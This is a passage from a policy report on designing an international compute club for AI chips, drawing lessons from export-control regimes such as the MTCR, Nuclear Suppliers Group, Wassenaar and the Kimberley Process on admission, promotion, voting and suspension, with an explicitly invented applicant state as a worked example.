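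According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese body, openly contrasts an inclusive path centred on WAICO with an American path of export controls and small exclusive groups. This description flatters China, which has also used export controls on critical minerals. But it would be accurate if a club gave poorer countries only restrictions.

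As it stands, WAICO hardly reduces a compute club's leverage, because it supplies no chips and states can belong to both. Suppose WAICO's training courses and open models are worth 3 to a state in the ten-state example. At q = 0.5, a member of both organisations gets 33 and a state that leaves the compute club gets 31, so staying is still better by 2. If the compute club banned its members from joining WAICO, staying would be worth 30 and leaving 31, so members would leave and the club would break up.

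WAICO would become a real rival if China used the matching platform to distribute Huawei's chips. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, shared equally among the other 36 signatories, would give each the equivalent of about 2,400 H100s. That might be enough to draw away club members with modest compute needs, but not those with frontier ambitions.

Some states will be able to bargain with both sides. Indonesia and Brazil signed the WAICO treaty in July, four months before the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to them. The licence requirement can't explain why they signed, but it gives both countries a new reason to ask what China can supply. A compute club could respond well by offering them a clear way out of the requirement, which the present American rule doesn't provide.

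### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety without offering each other chips in return. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited Washington in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. They agreed at the three-day summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

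Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but doesn't specify any. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

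These steps cover small parts of the first two stages on MIRI's path. The incident channel resembles the secure channels of the second stage, and the understanding on military AI could have gone into the declaration that opens the first stage. The two governments have not announced any exchange of data centre locations or advance notice of training runs, which a club would need before it could verify anything.

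On chips, the United States has moved in the opposite direction. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced the licence requirement for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies abroad. Washington may see this as leverage for later talks, but it hasn't said which safety measures, if any, would lead it to relax the controls. Without such an offer, the prospect of getting chips gives China no reason to accept inspections.

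Full membership for China therefore seems out of reach for now, and a separate status would need an offer that the US government shows no sign of making. A club founded in the next year or two would have to start without China. It could prepare for later cooperation with China by putting its rules for the largest training runs in a short separate agreement, which China could sign without joining the club or gaining a vote.

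## Setting admission tests and promotion between tiers

A state has most reason to improve its controls just before a club admits it. Afterwards it has much of what it wanted, and in the supplier regimes, which decide by consensus, it can veto its own expulsion. Ukraine, China and India have each applied to one or more of these regimes since the 1990s. The results depended heavily on what members asked for beforehand and what they could still withhold afterwards.

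### Ukraine and the missile regime

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had hundreds of Scud missiles and a space industry that hoped to launch foreign satellites. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime dominated the launch market and restricted their space cooperation with outsiders. The regime promises its members no special access to technology, but governments expected some. *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (Beck 2000) quotes a Brazilian spokesperson who called membership "a passport" to technologies that other countries had mastered.

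American and Ukrainian officials began talks on missiles in October 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*. The United States could block any applicant to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and from 1993 it insisted that new members give up their offensive missiles unless they were among the five recognised nuclear powers. Ukraine refused. *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* (Diamond, 1998) reports that the United States dropped the demand in March 1998. Ukraine could keep its Scuds until they wore out, although they were the kind of missile the regime exists to control, and could build new short-range missiles.

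In return, Ukraine gave the United States a concession unrelated to missiles by cancelling the sale of a $45 million turbine for a nuclear reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, expected the space business to make up for the loss. Two launches would have been enough, since each was worth at least $40 million. American officials hoped the cancellation would delay the reactor, but Russia replied at once that its own factories could make the turbine, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ukraine Keeps Missiles, Agrees Not to Sell Turbines to Iran* (1998).

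About two years later, smugglers sent six of Ukraine's Kh-55 cruise missiles to China, and in 2001 six more to Iran. These missiles can carry nuclear warheads about 3,000 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Admits Missile Transfers* reports that forged papers named Russia, another member of the regime, as the destination. The papers were plausible because Ukraine was sending hundreds of the same missiles to Russia. Ukraine's security service identified the dealers only in 2004. An aide to the prosecutor-general blamed a criminal group, while a Ukrainian legislator said that documents showed Kuchma had approved the sales. The United States, which had sponsored Ukraine's admission, played down the affair in public and offered to help prevent a repeat. The other members could not have expelled Ukraine without its consent.

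### China's application to the missile regime

China applied to the same regime in 2004 with export rules much like a member's. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, acknowledges that China borrowed from the regime's guidelines and control list to write the missile export regulations it issued in 2002.

Enforcement was much weaker. Victor Zaborsky, a researcher at the University of Georgia, wrote in SpaceNews that China's commerce ministry had seven people to license all exports of dual-use goods related to weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody checked on the goods after delivery. Between January 2001 and April 2005, the US State Department sanctioned foreign companies 115 times for irresponsible exports, and 80 of those sanctions were against Chinese companies.

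In October 2004, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime failed to agree on China's application to join. "They're not there yet," an American official said, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. A year later, members didn't consider the application. Russia and Britain gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, according to an article that China Digital Times reproduced, but every member wanted China to do more. In 2006 an American official still complained of "irregular enforcement", the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* reports.

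The regime's criteria were so vague that China could not know how many licensing officers, checks or prosecutions would be enough. Even good enforcement might not have satisfied the United States, which also feared that shared space technology would improve China's nuclear missiles. A government has little reason to spend money on enforcement if it suspects it will be rejected anyway.

Refusing China let the members keep their technology and avoid a Chinese veto, but it didn't stop the exports. Although China has agreed to follow the regime's guidelines, the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites an April 2026 American report that names entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of equipment used in its ballistic missiles.

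### India's exemption and its applications

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should sell most nuclear goods only to states that open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. India has nuclear weapons but never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it keeps its weapons sites closed, so the rule excluded it from these sales.

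The United States proposed an exemption for India in 2008. Six members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) led calls for conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted to end trade if India tested another bomb and to ban sales to India of technology that can make bomb material. New Zealand also wanted a review, perhaps every two years, and the return of nuclear supplies if India ended inspections, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. India demanded a "clean" exemption, meaning one without conditions.

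After three days of American pressure, India got nearly that. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists India's commitments. India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and accept inspection of the civilian sites. It would not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it would bring its export controls into line with the group's. It also repeated an existing promise not to test nuclear weapons. In exchange, it could buy reactors and fuel from any member willing to sell, while its weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors.

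New Zealand declared that a test would void the exemption, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the 2008 text provides only for a meeting if a member thinks one is necessary, and any single member could then block a cut-off. The strongest safeguard was an American law, outside the group's rules, that would stop American sales after a test unless the president intervened. The group could have kept more leverage by letting the exemption expire every few years unless every member agreed to renew it. Any member worried about a test could then have ended the trade, but so could a member with an unrelated grudge.

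India's next applications showed that such grudges are a danger. Italy blocked its entry to the missile regime in October 2015. Davenport's *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* cites an official who thought the likely reason was a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had arrested for killing a fisherman. The following June nobody objected before the deadline, according to King's College London's *This time, no objection to India's MTCR membership* (2016), and India became a member.

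An official told the Arms Control Association that one of India's main motives for joining was to strengthen its bid for membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The bid failed that same month, when the group's 48 members did not reach consensus despite heavy American and Indian lobbying (Kimball 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). China led the opposition and pointed out that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

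The Nuclear Suppliers Group had less to offer India in 2016 than in 2008, because the exemption had already given India access to nuclear trade. Membership would have added a vote and some prestige. India adopted the controls of the Missile Technology Control Regime partly to gain these, and it has since joined the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group as well. Withholding a seat can evidently influence an applicant for years, even after the applicant has received the material benefits.

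### China's reactors in Pakistan

China's own entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group took only four months. It applied on 26 January 2004 (Kerr and Boese, *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*) and joined in May. That month, a US House committee held a hearing to question American support for China's membership, given China's ties with Pakistan (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

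Like India, Pakistan has nuclear weapons and sites closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule barred members from selling it reactors. China had already built one reactor at Pakistan's Chashma site and agreed to build a second. The group let China finish the second under provisions that "grandfather" (exempt) deals made before a state joins. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that, according to people who were present, China listed its remaining commitments to Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell any more power reactors.

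By 2010 China was preparing to build two more reactors at Chashma. Its foreign ministry described them as part of a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Horner's *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal* reports that an American official insisted the 2004 declaration covered only the first two. The other members did not agree on a response, and China gave them only vague assurances. The total there has since reached five, and the United States accepts only two of them as consistent with China's commitments.

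The other members could cite China's declaration but couldn't enforce it, since the group's guidelines aren't binding and China could veto any collective decision. Exempting one favoured state also makes it harder to refuse the next, and Hibbs thinks the exemption for India made matters worse. China had wanted any exemption to apply without discrimination, and Hibbs calls the American deal with India a "game changer" for China and Pakistan.

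### Members that only copied the rules

The broadest evidence on admissions comes from *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (Beck, Craft and colleagues, 2002). Their team at the University of Georgia interviewed or surveyed more than 100 officials and outside experts over a year, including officials from 24 countries. Few people returned the written survey, so the findings come mostly from the interviews.

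Some states had qualified by doing little more than copying a regime's control lists and issuing regulations, and had then paid little attention to enforcement. These states could endanger everyone else, because members examined trade with one another less carefully than trade with outsiders. A smuggler based in a weak member state could obtain controlled goods more easily than one in a non-member such as India or Pakistan, and then send them on. Beck and colleagues described this danger as theoretical. Smugglers had already exploited something similar with Ukraine's cruise missiles, but Ukraine had not yet discovered it.

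Admitting a powerful state and hoping it would improve hadn't clearly worked either. Many of the officials thought letting Russia into the missile regime had been a mistake, while others believed its exports would have been worse if it had stayed outside. Russia had also claimed that a contract for a reactor in India was exempt from the 1992 rule because it dated from 1988, and China later made the same kind of argument about Chashma.

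Beck and colleagues recommended pausing admissions until a new institution could manage a larger membership. Any state that still had to be admitted for political reasons should first give solid evidence of enforcement, and both new and existing members should show that they could sustain it. For other states, they proposed improving adherent status. An adherent follows a regime's rules without being a member, as Israel and Romania have done with the missile regime, but adherents gained little at the time. Under the proposal, adherents that enforced their controls would receive some of the members' privileges in technology trade and more of the members' information. Their status would improve step by step. Beck and colleagues warned that this status should not look like permanent second-class membership, to which China and India were particularly sensitive.

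Two decades later, *Multilateral export controls* (de Salazar Serantes, 2024), by a Spanish diplomat who has attended more than 30 of the regimes' plenary meetings, proposes something similar. Outsiders would endorse a statement of principles and receive something in return, such as technology, investment or a place in supply chains. The two-tier version of the ten-state example supports both proposals, since associates with half the obligations needed four-fifths of the access to be as stable as the core.

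*Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* (2004), another University of Georgia study, would limit membership to active exporters. By Beck and colleagues' count, only 23 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 40 members had relevant nuclear capabilities or industries in 2002, so 17 states could veto controls on goods they didn't make. That is a good reason to be careful about granting votes, but not to exempt states from obligations, because smugglers often work through ports in countries that don't make the goods themselves. De Salazar Serantes thinks effective regimes should in theory include these hubs as well as suppliers, although in practice political differences among them can paralyse the group.

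A compute club could apply the exporters-only argument to its core and still bring every hub into the associate tier. It would need one exception for states that host a great deal of compute. They should be able to reach the core without making chips, because the club can't inspect their data centres without their help.

### A procedure for admission

The club should publish its criteria before anyone applies, and base them as far as possible on results, such as those of random chip checks. With fixed criteria, an applicant knows what to work on, and a member can't easily block it over an unrelated dispute. But a state can hire the required number of officers and give them nothing to do, or meet every test while its government grows close to a hostile power. Political discretion would let members deal with such cases, but they might also admit friendly but careless states, and other states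 might stop trying to qualify.

The balance between fixed criteria and members' discretion should differ by tier. An associate has no veto and the club can stop its deliveries, so admitting the wrong one does fairly little harm, and admission can be almost automatic for applicants who meet the criteria. A core member's vote is hard to take back, so existing core members should keep some discretion over promotion. They should have to give their reasons in writing, and a refusal should lapse after a year or two unless they renew it.

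Inspection should come before entry, while the applicant still wants access. This is slow, and a government that waits two years for inspectors may turn to Huawei. The club could admit states first and inspect them later, but if a state failed, the club would have to take away access that the state's companies had started to rely on, which is much harder than withholding it. The club would do better to employ enough inspectors and pay for customs equipment in poor countries. Zaborsky wanted the United States to offer China similar help with training and equipment.

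New members would then serve a probation, whose length is hard to set. Two years would have caught neither of the worst cases. Stolen missiles began to leave Ukraine about two years after it joined, and the theft came to light only around four years after that. Zaborsky reported that the nuclear group had no cause to regret China's membership after sixteen months, but the dispute over the new reactors came years later. A probation of six or seven years might have caught both, but few governments would accept one. The club should use a short probation to find incompetence and keep checking members afterward for bad faith.

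Those checks have to cover trade between full members too. Members could still buy without a licence, as long as the destination government confirmed to the club that each shipment had arrived. If Russia had had to confirm the arrival of every Kh-55, the forged papers would probably have failed quickly. This requirement would add some paperwork and delay for honest buyers.

The club can't recall chips it has delivered, so it should release them in steps, but the steps can't be too small. Suppose an associate in the ten-state example gets access worth 12 a year during probation and 20 afterwards, and outside suppliers could replace half the value of the club's chips (q = 0.5). After subtracting the state's costs and its own contribution to safety, membership is worth 8 a year during probation and 16 afterwards, compared with 10 outside. Relative to staying outside, the state loses 4 over a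 two-year probation, then gains 6 in its first year of full access. If it is never promoted, it loses 2 every year. Raising access during probation to 14 would remove the loss but leave the club with less extra access to offer at promotion.

An applicant will accept a loss during probation only if it believes the promise of promotion, so the review needs a date. In 2006 the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had 34 members, and China and eleven other applicants, including Romania, Latvia and Kazakhstan, had received no invitation. Ten years later the MTCR (2016) announced India as its 35th member, and it still has 35. When a state joins a compute club, the club should set the date of the state's first review. If the state fails, the club should tell it which criterion it missed and when it can try again. Dated reviews would force the core members to decide even when they would rather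 not, and each state that passed would dilute the others' votes.

Finally, the club should not exempt contracts signed before a state joins. A closed list of exempt deals, each with an end date, would be easier on the applicant's companies, but China gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group a list, and members were still arguing about it years later. Without exemptions, an applicant has to cancel or renegotiate any deal that breaks the rules, or wait to join until the deal runs out. Some useful states would join later, and the club might have to help pay for cancellations.

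### An invented applicant

Suppose a country called Halvia makes no chips and has no frontier developer, but has cheap electricity, a busy port and data centres with 60,000 H100s. It copied the club's chip list into law two years ago and has four licensing officers. One of its data centre operators rents 12,000 of the H100s to a company that the club's rules forbid it to serve, and the contract has three years left. Halvia applies to become an associate and asks for 100,000 more H100s over five years.

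The published criteria require inspectors to be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of a country's chips are missing. Inspectors pick 300 of Halvia's chips at random and can't find two of them. On that evidence, up to about 2 percent of its chips, or some 1,200, could be missing, so Halvia fails. The inspectors also place ten orders through shell companies that plan to re-export the chips, and Halvia's officials stop three of them.

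Halvia hires 20 officers, and the club pays for their training. The new officers discover that one operator has been moving servers between sites without telling anyone, and they correct the register. Ten months later the inspectors check 800 chips and can't find three, which puts the likely maximum share of missing chips just under 1 percent. Officials stop nine of ten new test orders. Halvia has now passed both tests, though the repeat delayed it by almost a year.

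That leaves the rental contract, which Halvia asks the club to exempt because it is older than the application. The club refuses, but lets Halvia choose between ending the contract now and joining when it expires in three years. Halvia's government uses a loan from the club to pay the operator to cancel. A less eager government might have given up on joining, and the club would have lost its chance to inspect 60,000 chips.

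| Year | Status | H100s released | H100s still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Associate on probation | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 2 | Associate on probation | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | Full associate | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | Full associate; review for the core at the end of the year | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 5 | Core member, if promoted | 35,000 | 0 |

Because early deliveries are small, the club still holds 80 percent of the chips when probation ends. It will have no chips left to withhold by the end of the fifth year, so it has to agree on a further allowance before then.

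In the third year, a smuggler ships 400 chips out of Halvia on papers naming another member as the buyer. That member's government reports that nothing has arrived. Halvia opens an investigation within a week and prosecutes the exporter. The club holds back one delivery until the investigation ends but keeps the review date, because states would stop reporting cases if they expected to lose their promotion over each one.

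By the end of the fourth year, Halvia hosts 125,000 H100s, above the published threshold of 100,000 for a core state without chip production. It has also met the core's full obligations for twelve months, including audits and early notice of large training runs. One core member objects over a fishing rights dispute, but the objection doesn't count because the member gives no safety reason.

Another core member has the more serious worry that Halvia's newly elected government is friendly with a rival supplier, which no published criterion covers. The rules let two-thirds of the core postpone a promotion for one year if they give written reasons, but only half want to, so Halvia gets its vote. If the worried member is right, the core will have to deal with a state that helps write the rules.

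## Voting, suspension and removal

Supplier regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement take every decision by consensus, so any member can block a new control or its own expulsion. If Halvia had joined Wassenaar instead of an invented compute club, and its new government had turned out to be hostile, the other members could not have removed it.

### How consensus gets harder with size

Suppose each member has a 98 percent chance of agreeing to a proposal, whatever the others do. The chance that all N members agree is then 0.98^N.

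| Members | Nobody objects | At most one objects | At most two object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 42 | 43% | 79% | 95% |

A group of seven, the size at which the nuclear and missile regimes began, would pass most of its proposals. A group the size of Wassenaar would pass fewer than half, even if each member were just as likely to agree. If the larger group could overrule one or two objectors, it would pass about the same share as the small one.

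In practice, states don't decide independently. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 26 belong to the European Union. If those 26 always took the same position, there would be only 17 separate voters and a 71 percent chance of agreement. Governments also drop or weaken proposals they expect another member to reject, so the number of open vetoes understates the effect of the consensus rule.

A hostile member matters more than either of these. If one state agrees to only a tenth of proposals and each of the others still agrees to 98 percent, the chance of consensus is 9 percent in a group of seven and 4 percent in a group of 42.

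The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members disagree. In COCOM, the most sensitive goods could go to a Communist state only if every member consented, as Ford (2022) explains in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*. In Wassenaar, one objection keeps a new item off the common list, and sales continue. A compute club could borrow COCOM's approach by automatically controlling every chip above a set speed and requiring agreement to release it. An obstructive member could then keep outdated chips under control for years, so each control would need an expiry date.

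### Wassenaar since 2022

Russia had been COCOM's main target. According to Ford, the United States was reluctant to admit it to Wassenaar, but gave way when Russia agreed not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium.

Russia was chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most members stopped working with the Russian chair, who made an official visit to Belarus on the regime's behalf about a week later. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* also reports that Wassenaar members submitted 105 proposals for the control lists that year. They agreed on a fair number of changes, including new entries for supersonic flight technology and submarine motors, but not on quantum technology or 3D printing. Brockmann thought those would have needed more time even without the war, because it is hard to describe a fast-moving technology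 in a way that doesn't soon go out of date.

Russia's obstruction was plainer by 2023. According to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* (2024), Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, and the Dutch trade minister expected it might also block a Dutch proposal on chipmaking machines. Russia also accepted very few states as chairs. Brazil was one of them, and for a time it chaired the missile and nuclear regimes at once.

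Neither of those regimes could agree on a public statement after its annual meeting in 2022 or 2023. Wassenaar could still publish one because its chair issues the statement without needing everyone's approval. A compute club should likewise exempt routine business from the veto, for example by rotating the chair alphabetically.

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed continuing the Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* sets out their options. Expelling Russia would have required Russia's own vote, and trying might have driven away other members. Replacing the arrangement would have taken years of diplomacy, and many countries' laws rely on its lists. European governments also feared that a replacement would openly target China.

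Governments instead adopted the blocked controls in their own laws. A veto prevents a common entry, but each government can still restrict its own exports without the others' permission. France acted in February 2024, Britain in March and Canada in June, and at least half a dozen others followed that year.

This worked largely because Russia is not an important supplier of the technology in question. If the Netherlands had vetoed controls on advanced chipmaking machines, the Dutch company ASML could have kept selling them even if every other country had adopted the controls. A compute club could act without a member whose goods it doesn't need, but it would have to bargain with an indispensable supplier.

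### The American licence exception

The United States turned these parallel controls into a kind of tier on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) requires a licence to export certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools, transistor technology and metal-printing machines to any country, but exempts countries that control the same item with equivalent technical limits.

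| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Countries with equivalent controls on the item | No licence application for that item |
| Other countries in a favoured group | Licence, normally approved |
| Most remaining countries | Licence, decided case by case |
| Countries of national security concern or under an American arms embargo | Licence, normally refused |

A government moves up by changing its law, after which the Bureau adds it to a public table. Eight countries qualified for at least one item on the first day. Denmark and Finland followed on 17 September, Norway on 1 November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December, according to the Bureau's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The table treats each item separately, so all 14 qualified for quantum computers but only five for metal-printing machines.

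The attraction for a compute club is that promotion takes no vote. Italy probably held up India's application to the missile regime over India's arrest of two Italian marines, and it could not have blocked a country's place in this table that way. It is less clear whether the exception led any government to adopt controls, because France, Britain and Canada had adopted theirs months before and the Bureau describes its rule as the product of long discussions with partners. The exception did at least reward governments promptly for something they had agreed to do.

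The weakness is that the United States alone decides which countries are in the table. It judges whose controls are equivalent and can remove a country without consulting the rest. CSIS expects that the United States may return to imposing its rules on foreign companies if partners don't match them. South Korea and Taiwan, which both hold chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain, were missing from the December 2024 table. A country could also qualify for the exception just by controlling exports, without regulating any AI developers.

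### Where the two systems stand in 2026

Because EU countries kept separate national control lists, a company could move goods freely from a country that controlled them to one that didn't, and export them from there. In 2025 the European Commission closed much of this loophole by adding items whose listing had been blocked at Wassenaar to the EU's common list, according to Hogan Lovells's *EU updates dual-use control list*. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that this was the Commission's first such step without international consensus since the invasion of Ukraine.

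The new European entries closely follow the American ones. For example, quantum computers are item 4A506 on the EU's list (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, 2025) and item 4A906 on the American list. Britain scheduled matching rules for December 2025. Counting the EU's members, at least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 states have now adopted some of the controls that Wassenaar could not adopt.

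Wassenaar still meets. In December 2025 its members updated the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. South Korea took over as chair for 2026, and a thirtieth-anniversary meeting is planned for that December.

*Export Controls Beyond Security* treats "Wassenaar minus one" as a sign that true multilateral coordination is failing. SIPRI is more hopeful, noting in June 2026 that proposals for a replacement had gained little support and that Wassenaar had given governments a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before they adopted them separately. Both views fit the record, since the experts' discussions have survived the deadlock but the controls have taken longer to spread. Experts were already discussing quantum technology in 2022, and the EU's common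 controls on it came three years later.

A compute club's founding terms could allow two-thirds of the core members to adopt a new control among themselves immediately and to limit licence-free trade in the controlled item to states that had done the same. A member that objected would not have to adopt the control, but it would lose licence-free trade in that item with the members that had.

### Removing a member from the Kimberley Process

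The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 to keep rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds, has removed a member even though it makes decisions by consensus. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country that is removed loses most of its legal market.

In 2004 a review team visited the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The team found that the country could not account for the origin of a large part of the diamonds it exported. That July the scheme's chair removed the country from the list of participants. It returned in 2007, after improving its controls.

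Zimbabwe, by contrast, was not suspended after its soldiers killed many miners while taking control of the Marange diamond fields in late 2008. A review team recommended suspension the next year, but participants could not agree on it, partly because several African governments supported Zimbabwe. The participants settled for a work plan and a monitor, and in 2011 they approved exports from Marange.

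Congo had fewer allies willing to defend it than Zimbabwe did, and the evidence against it was a gap between two sets of figures. The scheme's rules also admit only states able to meet its requirements, and Congo could hardly claim to be one. In Zimbabwe, the government's army had committed the violence. The scheme defined conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so Zimbabwe's defenders could argue that the killings were outside the scheme's remit.

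The need for consensus has since protected Russia, a bigger producer. In 2022 participants could not even agree to discuss Russian diamonds and the war in Ukraine at a meeting in Botswana.

A compute club would find cases like Congo's easier to handle, because chips missing from a register are as easy to count as diamonds, and a government's friends have less room to dispute a number than a judgement about its conduct. But some serious breaches won't be countable, and the club needs a rule for those that doesn't depend on the accused.

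### The available rules

Suppose the core has seven members, the five main suppliers and two states that care a great deal about safety, and one of the seven is accused of breaking the rules.

| Rule for suspending a member | Who has to agree | What could save a guilty member |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All seven | Its own vote |
| Consensus minus the accused | The other six | One friend |
| Two-thirds of the others | Four of the other six | Three friends |
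| Weighted votes | States with enough combined weight | Its own weight, or a heavy friend |
| Automatic suspension | Nobody, once inspectors report a breach | Influence over the inspectors |

European states adopted consensus minus the accused in January 1992, in the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. Unusually, no other member was willing to block the suspension. The European Union has a similar rule, under which all the other governments must find a serious and persistent breach before the EU can suspend a member's votes. For years Poland and Hungary were both under investigation, and each promised to protect the other.

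Under a supermajority rule, a single friendly state cannot block action against a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority, and in April 2021 its members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's vote. Investigators had already found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, so governments were voting on the consequences of that finding. In a club of only seven members, though, three friendly states can block action, and three core states could easily belong to one alliance.

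The International Monetary Fund uses weighted votes. The United States has about 16 percent of them, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block those decisions on its own. A compute club could weight votes by each member's share of the chip supply. If that gave the United States 40 percent and suspension required two-thirds of all votes, the other members could never suspend it, because together they would have only 60 percent. If the rule excluded the accused state's votes, the other members could suspend it with two-thirds of the remaining 60 percent.

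Automatic suspension is quick and hard to block. The World Trade Organization's trade rulings are nearly automatic, since they take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But appointing the judges who hear appeals requires consensus. The United States, unhappy with some of their rulings, blocked new appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A club that suspended members automatically would therefore need to prevent any single member from blocking the appointment of inspectors. It would also need a quick appeals process, because inspectors make mistakes.

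### What leading states would accept

The United States would almost certainly refuse to join a club whose other members could expel it. It has insisted on a veto in the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, and China would probably want one too if it ever joined the club. Weighted votes or consensus would make the club easier to found, but would also protect the United States, which hosts the most frontier developers, from expulsion.

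The World Trade Organization's early history is more encouraging. In 1995 the United States accepted near-automatic rulings, including ones against it, probably because it expected to win often and the penalties were limited. A large state may accept a similar rule if the most it can lose at first is its vote, or one or two deliveries.

Expulsion would often be a poor punishment. If the club expelled the Netherlands, ASML could sell its machines to anyone, and q, the outside supply in the ten-state example, would rise for every other member. It would be wiser to suspend the Netherlands' vote and leave its export controls in place. The Netherlands might still leave in protest, but suspension would give it less reason to break with the club than expulsion would.

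These considerations point towards different rules for different decisions:

| Decision | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Pause new deliveries to a state | Automatic when inspectors report a serious breach; two-thirds of the other core members can lift it |
| Suspend a core member's vote | Two-thirds of the other core members, after a finding by inspectors |
| Demote a core member to associate | The same majority, if the breach continues for a year |
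| Expel a state | All core members except the accused and at most one other |

Which breaches count as serious, and how much a state should lose for each, are questions about punishment rather than voting. The rules would be weakest against the United States. To pause chip deliveries to it, Taiwan would have to refuse to manufacture for American companies, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The other members could realistically only take away the United States' vote and publish the finding of a breach.

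### Keeping unrelated quarrels out

Leading states already use chip and mineral controls in disputes that have nothing to do with either. SIPRI reports that China restricted exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi commented on Taiwan. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the United States extended its export blacklists in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by those already listed. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, the United States suspended the change until November 2026. In a club, a government could demote a state to win a tariff dispute, or overlook a real breach to secure a trade deal.

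Promotions can be just as political. In July 2026 the United States moved the United Arab Emirates into the group with its most generous licence exceptions, without a vote by any other state. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains the change, which includes a carve-out for advanced computing.

Members can face a large risk of being cut off if suppliers can act alone. Suppose each of the five suppliers has a 5 percent chance each year of a quarrel with a given associate serious enough that it wants to cut the associate off. If any one supplier can do so, the associate faces a 23 percent risk each year. In the ten-state example at q = 0.5, a state had reason to stay only while the risk of an undeserved cut-off was at most 20 percent, so this associate would leave. If four of the five must agree, the risk falls to about 3 in 100,000.

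As with consensus, that figure assumes that states decide independently. If three of the other suppliers always followed the United States, the risk would return to about 5 percent. That is tolerable for the associate but much higher than one would expect from the voting rule.

The club could also list the permitted grounds for demotion and refuse to hold a vote until its inspectors had reported on one of them. The state that brought the complaint could present its evidence but not vote. A suspension could lapse after six months unless the same majority renewed it, so a member with a grudge would need to win support again each time. These protections would slow the club's response to real cheating, so the pause in deliveries should come first and not depend on a vote.

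None of this would stop a supplier from using its licensing law, as the United States did when it required licences for chips sent to Singapore. The founding agreement would have to forbid members from restricting chip supplies to a state in good standing, except in an emergency and for at most, say, 60 days. After that, the supplier would have to win a vote or lift the restriction. If it did neither, it could lose its vote until it restored deliveries. That might restrain the Netherlands or Japan, but the United States could still decide that the dispute mattered more than its vote.

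## Detecting and punishing breaches

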